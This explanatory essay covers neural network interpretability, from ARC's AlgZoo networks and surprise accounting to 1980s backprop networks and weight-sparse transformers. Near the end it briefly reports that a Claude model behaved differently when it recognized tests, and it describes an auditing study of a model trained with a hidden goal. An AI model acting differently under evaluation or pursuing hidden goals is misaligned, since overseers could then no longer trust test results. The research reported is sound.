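|---|---|
| Input to A | 1 |
| Input to B | −1 |
| A to itself, B to itself | between −1 and 0 |
| A to B, B to A | 1 or more |
| A to the scores | positive for the first position, negative for the second |
| B to the scores | negative for the first position, positive for the second |

The simplest network with this pattern has only weights of 1 and −1. ARC built it by hand, and it is always right. After the first number, A holds x₀ if it is positive, and B holds −x₀ if it is negative. The network needs both units because ReLU would erase a negative number in A. After the second number, the activities are

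A = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)
B = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

For the list 0.5, −0.3, A is off and B is 0.8, which raises the score of the second position, where the smaller number is. The hidden units in the mirror-symmetry network compare values in the same way: one computes L − R and the other computes R − L.

In the trained network, some of the weights are not exactly 1 or −1, so A and B can both be on when the two numbers are close together. Suppose x₀ is positive, A's weight to itself is −p, and its weight to B is r. Then A = ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and B = ReLU(rx₀ − x₁), where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. This gives three regions:

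| Second number | Units that are on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| above rx₀ | A | first position, always right |
| between px₀ and rx₀ | both | depends on the balance between A and B |
| below px₀ | B | second position, always right |

If only A is on, x₁ is above rx₀ and therefore above x₀, so the first number is the smaller one. The same reasoning works for B. A negative x₀ gives three more similar regions, for a total of six.

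Within each region, the second score minus the first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers determined by the weights. When both hidden units are on, the network is always right only if a₀ equals a₁. ARC found that they agree to within about one part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer therefore has a slope slightly different from 1, and the network gets pairs between this line and x₁ = x₀ wrong.

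These pairs form two thin wedges, one for positive and one for negative x₀. A slope that is off by 1/2,048 turns the line by about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two wedges together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, and normally distributed pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction. The expected error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

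### An explanation as an estimate

By ARC's standard, an explanation of a trained network is an estimate of its accuracy deduced from its weights, which ARC calls a mechanistic estimate. (Strictly, the estimate should be of the loss that training minimized, but ARC treats loss and accuracy as interchangeable here.) Running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers also gives an estimate, but doesn't show why the network is that accurate.

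ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network whose weights seem to imply an average output of 0. Suppose it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Someone relying on samples would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. Someone making a mechanistic estimate would count the 100 observed outputs but keep guessing 0 for every other input until they found a reason in the weights to change that guess. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the rule of thumb is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

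One could make a crude estimate of a network's accuracy without looking at its weights, such as 10% for a network that chooses among ten positions. ARC judges an estimate by comparing its error with the error of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The calculation for the 10-parameter network takes only a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of pairs to be as precise. ARC conjectures that, with suitable advice about a network's structure, a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling.

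One objection is that the "advice" could simply contain the right answer. To test for this in the AlgZoo networks, ARC proposes adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions. A method whose advice only contains the original accuracy would fail this test.

Naming what each hidden unit does is a weaker standard, because it can explain why the network is usually right without explaining how often it is wrong. In the 10-parameter network, A and B do compare the two numbers. But the same description would fit a network in which a₀ and a₁ differed by 10%, and that network could get as many as 1.5% of pairs wrong, about 200 times the actual network's rate.

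In another respect, ARC's standard is less demanding than the one used for the 1986 networks, because it doesn't require a description in words of what each hidden unit tests. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be too complex for people to understand. An explanation could be as large as the network itself and written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. ARC contrasts this with most interpretability research, which aims for a partial understanding that people can follow.

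### Surprise accounting

A second measure, which ARC calls surprise accounting, addresses whether an explanation is complete. It measures coincidences in bits: something with a chance of 1 in 2 counts as one bit, 1 in 4 as two bits, and 1 in 2,048 as 11 bits. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts everything about the network that the explanation includes as an observation without giving a reason for it. The second part measures how unlikely the network's behavior still seems after the explanation. A longer explanation is therefore worthwhile only if it removes more surprise than it adds.

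ARC's introductory example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit has two halves that feed a final OR gate, and its output is true for all 256 input patterns. ARC explained this in stages:

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
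| also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also that every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The first observation helps because an OR gate with random inputs is true three quarters of the time. The pattern of NOT gates barely changes the total, but it leads to the last step, which shows that one half always outputs the opposite value to the other. One of the two is therefore always true, which makes the final OR always true.

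The 10-parameter network comes to about 40 bits:

- The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size: 14 bits.
- Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four regions with one active unit: 4 bits.
- The agreement between a₀ and a₁ to one part in 2,048 in each of the other two regions: 22 bits.

Rescaling adds no surprise, because it works for any network of this kind. Almost no surprise remains afterwards, because the calculation gives a result very close to the exact accuracy.

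The 4 bits in the second item seem unnecessary. For example, when x₀ is positive and only B is on, a₀ is r times a₁, and the first item already records that r is at least 1. The same is true in the other three regions, so 36 bits should be enough.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights. It judges the two to be plausibly equal for this network, because bringing a₀ and a₁ so close together probably took optimization. But ARC did not measure that optimization, and the only firm limit it mentions is the space needed to store the weights, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. The claim of full understanding is therefore reasonable but not precise.

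The measure also determines whether a lookup table counts as an explanation. If a network has memorized unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise, ARC accepts the table. If the network has learned a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule may need far fewer bits than the table.

### The 32-parameter network

The network for three numbers has four hidden units and is right on 98.5% of lists. ARC could again have divided the inputs into regions and checked each one, but would not have considered this an adequate explanation. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and each region adds to both the computation and the surprise.

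ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, which are ways of rearranging the network that leave it almost unchanged. For example, if the two hidden units in the 10-parameter network had perfectly matching weights, changing the sign of both inputs would only swap A and B. Three of the six regions would then be copies of the other three and would not need separate checks.

ARC made two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as random sampling, a much weaker result than for the 10-parameter network. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the 32-parameter network, but is less sure of this than for the 10-parameter one. The analysis led ARC to build a better network by hand, which is right on 99.99% of lists.

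### Five units of the 432-parameter network

The network for ten numbers has 16 hidden units and is right on 95.3% of lists. Its units could be on or off in 2¹⁶⁰ combinations over the ten steps. Most of these probably never occur, but checking regions one at a time is still infeasible. ARC instead looked for groups of hidden units that depend only on each other and the input.

It found such a pair in units 2 and 4. After rescaling, their weights are close to 1, −1 or 0, and each new number x changes them approximately as follows:

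new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)
new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Units 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, or to 0 if no number has been positive. When a new number arrives, unit 2 stores the old maximum and unit 4 stores how much the new number exceeds it. If the new number is smaller, unit 4 turns off.

Three more units build on this pair:

new unit 7 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x)
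new unit 6 = ReLU(unit 2 − x)
new unit 1 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x)

Unit 7 gives the difference between the running maximum and the newest number. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the second most recent number out of the maximum, because unit 2 has not yet taken that number into account. Unit 1 leaves out the third most recent number. With idealized weights of exactly 1 and −1, the list 0.4, 1.1, 0.7, 1.5, 0.9 gives these activities:

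| Newest number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the last row, unit 6 is lower than unit 7, so the second most recent number, 1.5, must be the largest. The units differ by 0.4, which is the gap between 1.5 and the second-largest number, 1.1. Unit 1 equals unit 7, so leaving out the third most recent number does not change the maximum.

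ARC extended this idea to a network that it built by hand, whose 22 hidden units provide the maximum of the list with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. This network is right on 99% of lists, but it doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 hidden units and makes more mistakes. ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in its own design.

Most of the remaining 11 units have many strong connections, so they do not separate into small groups. The descriptions of the five identified units are only approximate, and errors in describing one unit carry over to the units that depend on it. ARC did not work out how large these errors become, but they matter for estimating the network's accuracy, because an explanation has to account for the 4.7% of lists on which the network fails as well as those on which it succeeds.

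Running the network on 10,000 random lists estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is hard to beat. ARC publicly challenged others to match sampling on this network, and said it would consider success on most of its larger networks a major breakthrough. It expects that a solution would have to combine searching for meaningful units with using symmetries, and that most of the process would have to be automated.

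### Partial explanations from readers

Readers on the forum LessWrong soon posted their own analyses under *AlgZoo*. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8, and found that a simple formula predicts the inputs they receive from other hidden units. It adds a multiple of the largest number so far to a multiple of the second-largest, if that is positive. The multipliers depend on how many steps ago the largest number appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation overall and about 95% in some subsets. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behavior, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

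Martin Keane examined the whole network. Removing almost any of its 16 hidden units made it much less accurate. Keane described the hidden activities as following a spiral over the steps. The output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position in the list. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, helps the network distinguish the second-largest number from the largest. The direction of this shift depends on which of the two numbers came first.

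Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this argument into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. That would require deducing the correlations from the weights, whereas Keane had observed them by running the network. Keane then tried a different approach. After a large number arrives, the same hidden units tend to stay on from step to step. If one knows which units are on, ReLU has no further effect, and one can multiply the weights for all the steps into a single matrix. But each pair of positions for the largest and second-largest numbers needs its own matrix, and a list of ten numbers has 90 such pairs.

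Keane's most useful finding may be that the network is right every time if one replaces all but the two largest numbers with zeros. Its mistakes must therefore depend on the other eight numbers. An analysis of how the network handles two numbers can explain much of its success, but by itself it would predict an accuracy of 100% instead of 95.3%. Predicting the correct figure would also require working out how often the smaller numbers cause mistakes.

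### After January 2026

By mid-November 2026, ARC had published no follow-up that explained the 432-parameter network. That year it made progress mainly on networks with random weights, for which it developed estimates that can compete with sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improving these estimates.

Unlike the AlgZoo networks, those networks are untrained, so their weights contain no learned algorithm. They also pass information through separate layers, whereas a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, because reusing weights makes complicated structure more likely to arise by chance.

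Training adds the problem of finding the structure and using it in an estimate. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the organization did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. In *Returning to ARC*, from the same year, ARC's returning executive director assessed two assumptions behind the program. The director thought it very likely that every regular behavior of a computation has an explanation, but gave less than even odds to the second assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior by training.

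## What made the 1986 networks explicable and why the method did not scale

A full explanation of a network gives the right output for every input, states what each hidden unit tests, shows why the weights have their pattern, and lets someone build the network by hand, including versions for larger inputs. Explanations of the small networks of 1985 and 1986 meet these four requirements to very different degrees. Three networks from ARC's AlgZoo collection are included for contrast.

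| Network | Possible inputs | Hidden units | Weights and biases | What its makers published | How far the explanation goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, one hidden unit | 4 | 1 | 7 | all weights | all four requirements, with parity as the larger version |
| Mirror symmetry | 64 | 2 | 17 | all weights | all four, but the largest weight doubles with each added pair |
| Four-input parity | 16 | 4 | 25 | hidden codes | all four for the idealized network; only the signs of the trained weights |
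| Binary addition | 16 | 3 | about 40 | hidden codes and a diagram | two units in words in 1985; the codes explain the third |
| 8-3-8 encoder | 8 | 3 | 59 | hidden codes | geometry explains the outputs and gives a recipe; half the codes have no yes-or-no description |
| Family trees | 288 | 30 | 630 | 144 of the weights | three units in words |
| Second-largest of two numbers | unlimited | 2 | 10 | all weights | all units, and the error rate |
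| Second-largest of three numbers | unlimited | 4 | 32 | all weights | an accuracy estimate about as efficient as sampling |
| Second-largest of ten numbers | unlimited | 16 | 432 | all weights | five units, approximately |

How easily a network can be explained depends on more than its size. The encoder has 59 weights and biases but only eight possible inputs, each with a single unit on, so a reader can work through it as eight short cases. ARC's network for three numbers has 32 weights but accepts any three real numbers, so a reader can't go through its inputs one by one. Six conditions that made the early networks readable account for most of the difference, though some matter more than others.

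### Every input can be listed

A network with n on-off inputs has 2^n possible input patterns. A computer that ran a billion patterns per second would need the following times to try them all:

| Inputs | Patterns | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 64 billionths of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Anyone can check a claim about the symmetry network on all 64 input patterns. Even small language models have far too many possible inputs for this. The ones that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* read up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 2,048, so the number of possible full-length inputs has 848 digits.

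A list of regions can sometimes replace the list of inputs. ARC used six regions to cover all pairs of real numbers that its 10-parameter network could take as input, but the number of regions also grows exponentially. Researchers therefore usually rely on samples, and a description that fits one sample may not fit another.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often descriptions of single weights hold up on new text. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to pick out such places. A description passed if restoring the weight only at the places the program picked out recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter. In Pythia-70m,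 an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters, 12% of the sampled weights passed on the text used to write the descriptions. On fresh text 5% passed, and only 0.4% held up reliably over ten further samples. This gap can't arise in the symmetry task, because the sample includes all 64 possible patterns.

### The correct function is known in advance

Rumelhart and colleagues had chosen the parity task, so they knew what the network computed and could look for hidden units that did something relevant to it, such as counting active inputs. But knowing the function does not guarantee that one can explain how the network computes it, as Weijters and colleagues found with their day-of-the-week network.

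Nobody can write down the right continuation of every text a language model might be given. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers have to search for the units of explanation with special tools, and they can't easily tell whether what a tool finds is something the network uses or an artifact of the tool.

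In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model and trained it on simple children's stories. Each layer contains a bank of 8,192 hidden units, and only the eight most active units pass on their activity. The bank's output is therefore always a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active unit, so researchers can check an interpretation of that output against the correct answer.

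They then tried two popular tools on one of these layers. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of a few features. The features it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the true vectors, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. They had told both tools how many features to look for and how many were active at once. For an ordinary language model, nobody knows either number or has the true vectors to check the result against.

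### Few spare hidden units

The XOR and symmetry networks have the fewest hidden units that their layouts allow. Extra units increase the number of possible explanations, as Méloux and colleagues found for XOR. But the 1985 report noted that extra hidden units shortened training in virtually all of its simulations. Minimal networks often fail to learn at all. In the 2026 symmetry reimplementation, a third of the runs got stuck. Anyone who trains networks for use has good reason to add units, even if this makes the weights somewhat harder to interpret.

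A shortage of units also causes problems in language models. A model may have far more concepts to represent than units, which leads to superposition. Korznikov and colleagues showed this by training a smaller, ordinary layer to imitate one of their sparse layers, and found that each unit in the smaller layer mixed about 150 of the original units. Gao and colleagues likewise found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both better at prediction and easier to interpret.

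Networks seem to be easiest to explain when the number of units matches the number of things the task requires the network to represent, which isn't quite the same as having as few units as possible. XOR requires one signal besides the two inputs, and the network has one hidden unit to supply it. Nobody knows how many things a network would need to represent for English.

### Saturated units

A reader can treat a saturated unit as a yes-or-no test, but some hidden units in the early networks weren't saturated. The encoder used activities of 0.5, and both hidden units of the symmetry network had activities of about 0.25 on symmetric strings. These exceptions made the networks little harder to explain because there were only a few codes or net inputs to work out.

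Gao and colleagues tested how well the condition holds in their language models. For each unit in the part of the model responsible for a task, they chose two values, forced the unit to take one or the other, and measured the loss in performance. This often worked, though the results were noisy. It worked better in models with more nonzero weights, but in those models the part responsible for a task was larger.

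One of the units that need more than two values tracks how deeply a Python list is nested. It has three meaningful levels: outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The model computes the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If that account is right, a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to fail to close a nested list properly. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability failed in this way. An explanation that treated the unit as only on or off would not have predicted this failure.

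### One hidden layer

Each hidden unit in the XOR, parity and symmetry networks has inputs and an output with known meanings. The family-tree network has more layers, and none of its hidden units has both. Its 24 person inputs feed six hidden units, and its 12 relationship inputs feed another six. These 12 units feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds the outputs. The central units therefore connect only to other hidden units. The three units that Rumelhart and colleagues described all receive their input directly from the person inputs. They gave no account of the 18 units in the two later hidden layers.

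The 1985 report made the practice of reading solutions from the weights known, but it also contains a larger network whose weights nobody interpreted in print. The network had to complete sequences in which two letters determine the four digits that follow. It had five input units, 30 hidden units and three outputs. Every hidden unit was connected to every other and to itself, giving the network about 1,200 weights and biases. After training on 20 of the 25 sequences, it completed four of the other five correctly, and all five in a second run from different starting weights. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that it had clearly captured the rule. They remarked that hidden units could solve the task by holding information for a fixed time, but they didn't describe what any hidden unit did, either in this network or in a version with 60 hidden units, in which the letters could arrive at varying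 times.

The shift-register task that Rumelhart and colleagues studied suggests one reason why intermediate steps are hard to read. A ring of three or five units had to move a pattern two places to the left in two time steps. When they forced all the biases to be negative, the network always learned to move the pattern one place per step. Without this restriction, some networks instead inverted the pattern, exchanging every on and off, then inverted it back at the second step and reached the same final answer. An intermediate state can take any form that the later weights can undo, so a reader who expects the pattern itself halfway through may look for the wrong thing.

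### A regularity that the weights repeat

In the parity recipe, every input has the same weight to every hidden unit, so a single statement covers 16 weights. One rule also covers the 12 input weights of the symmetry network. The negation network copies three bits, or flips them if a fourth bit is on. Training reduced all its weights to zero except those that compute three XORs, each between the fourth bit and one of the others. Two of the XORs use a hidden unit that detects "neither on" and the third uses one that detects "both on", so anyone who understands XOR can understand the network with little extra work.

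Without such repetition, an explanation cannot condense what a network has learned. Rumelhart and colleagues also trained networks to associate random vectors. If the pairs are truly random, the shortest description of a correct network may be the list of pairs. The family trees are an intermediate case, since the English and Italian families have the same structure and most of the first six hidden units ignore the difference between them.

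The network that adds numbers modulo 113 helps show which of the six conditions matter most. It has more than 200,000 weights, far more units than the task needs, graded activities and more than one stage of processing. Yet Nanda and colleagues explained it in a few lines of trigonometry. Its 12,769 inputs can be listed, the correct function is known, and the weights repeat the same calculation at five frequencies. ARC's 432-parameter network has few units and a known function, but its inputs can't be listed and 11 of its 16 units still lack a simple description. This suggests that a listable set of inputs and regular weights matter more than having few units or saturated ones. But the comparison covers only two networks, and ARC also held its explanation to a higher standard.

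### Removing what a trained network doesn't need

If spare units help training but make the weights harder to read, one can train a large network and then cut it down. Mozer and Smolensky proposed this in 1989. They defined a unit's relevance as the amount by which the error would rise without it. To avoid testing every removal separately, they imagined a gate on each unit's output and used back-propagation to compute how the error would change as the gate began to close. They then removed the least relevant units. In small networks, this can combine the easy training of a large network with the readable weights of a minimal one.

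*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether removing weights makes a much larger network simpler, using a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the network's weights and retrained it to recover accuracy. Accuracy stayed within a few points of the original at 70% and fell by about 20 points at 90%.

For each of 100 classes, Zhang then searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class when every other node is held at its average activity. A node is one component of the model's internal activity or, for some parts of the attention layers, a group of components. In the original network, the average circuit contained 15% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. In the four main pruned networks, circuits that matched their models equally well were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

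The pruned circuits contained between three and nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had lost weights. The remaining weights also fell more cleanly into separate groups. Someone who looked only at the weights would have concluded that the network had become simpler, but its decisions depended on as many nodes as before. The experiments cover two closely related vision models, so other networks may behave differently.

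### Training with most of the weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, forcing weights to zero during training instead of afterward. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

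They also worked with known functions, on a small scale, by writing 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations and only one is right. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average activity. Disabling only that circuit severely damaged performance. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

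The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections, not many more than the XOR network. One unit in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher roughly a day.

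Unlike the XOR network, this circuit is part of a much larger network. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The components of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 such connections, and the account of that circuit omits other parts with 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues thought it would be hard to trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance.

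Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the components built for dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the general-purpose components that scattered weights require. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models never to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

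They also tried to use a sparse model to interpret an existing ordinary one. They trained the two side by side, with linear maps at each layer that translate one model's activity into the other's. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other kind of mark. A second experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

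Others have looked for forms of sparsity that need less computation. Korznikov and colleagues kept the weights dense and limited the number of active units. They tested the result by having a language model describe what activates a unit and then use the description to predict whether the unit would be active on new text. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% of the time for an ordinary model with the same prediction error. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The sparse model needed eight times as many hidden units per layer to match the ordinary model's error.

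Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, worked from finished models without training a separate network. They approximated a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which inserts a new set of units between its inputs and outputs, each with only a few connections on either side. The method worked on models with up to 27 billion parameters and found circuits with fewer connections than rival methods did. In the smallest model they also replaced all the attention and hidden-layer matrices at once, but then trained the nonzero values further because the errors of the separate approximations can add up. In the larger models they replaced only one matrix, which simplifies one step of the computation, but a reader would still have to connect that step to all the others.

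Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their test of single weights to one of the sparse OpenAI models without choosing a task first, and 15% of the nonzero weights had a description that held up reliably on new text. In a second pair of models, trained on short stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for its ordinary counterpart. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

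### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

Searching for the smallest circuit that performs a task may also construct a solution that the network itself doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments with models trained on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and less clearly on the third. Drori then looked for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but the model had no reason to have learned the nonsense rule at all.

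Another test used sentences in which one person urges another to do something, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" for the person named first. The sentences used to find the circuit always paired a man with a woman, so choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person worked just as well as choosing the one that fits the first. 77 of Drori's 100 searches found a circuit that performed well enough, but many of these circuits were almost always wrong when both people were the same sex. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% in those cases, so it can't have been relying on those circuits' rule.

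Some units also had different meanings in the circuit and the full model. One was active for questions in the circuit but didn't distinguish questions in the full model. This could not happen with the 1985 XOR network, because every connection in it is necessary, so the circuit is the whole network.

Part of the problem is layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. Deleting most of the nodes shrinks the total activity, so the normalization amplifies the rest. When Drori kept the scaling as it was in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Zhang's study of pruning limited the same effect. Drori's criticism applies to the search for circuits and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. Drori usually set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may be more faithful.

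Gao and colleagues had themselves written that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which exchanging any two activities that the explanation treats as equivalent must not change the result. The same kind of exchange rules out the label "not both" for the hidden unit in the XOR network. As another remedy, a researcher in the discussion of Drori's post suggested disabling randomly or even adversarially chosen sets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient choice.

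### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still aim to understand fully how neural networks work. Gao pointed to increasingly simple and faithful circuits as evidence of progress, and held that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out why a model behaves strangely. According to Barez and colleagues, supporters of this view also think that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures in future systems. They propose starting with fairly loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve.

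Others no longer aim to explain networks completely. Nanda, whose group explained the modular addition network, set out this position with colleagues in 2025. As Barez and colleagues summarize it, researchers should choose tasks on current models that resemble the problems they expect with more powerful models, and use whatever method works best, including methods that don't involve looking inside the network.

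For example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognized signs of a test. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity connected with this recognition and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. They didn't need to know how the model recognizes tests. In another study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams who didn't know the goal to find it, which let them compare the teams' methods directly.

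A separate question is whether the methods can reach the mechanisms that people most want to understand. When Gao announced the sparse models on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve much more than a few units. Gao and colleagues concede that their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behavior, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. ARC's standard already allows for this because it doesn't require a description in words.

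The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are suited to different claims. A partial explanation is enough to support the claim that suppressing a pattern changes a model's behavior in tests, since one can suppress it and run the tests. But a claim that a model will never behave in a certain way has to cover inputs nobody has tried, and there a partial explanation can be worse than none. Someone who trusted one of Drori's faulty circuits would have predicted that the model fails on sentences about two people of the same sex, when it usually succeeds. For the symmetry network, one can establish such a claim by running all 64 input patterns. For a large language model, it would take either a complete explanation or some guarantee that the unexplained parts don't matter, and no one has yet provided either.

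As a compromise for large models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart only on a narrow but important range of behavior, such as deception or the refusal of requests, and explaining that range thoroughly. This would take much less work than explaining everything. Researchers would still need to know in advance which situations belong to the range, and Drori's same-sex sentences fell only slightly outside the examples used to find the circuit.
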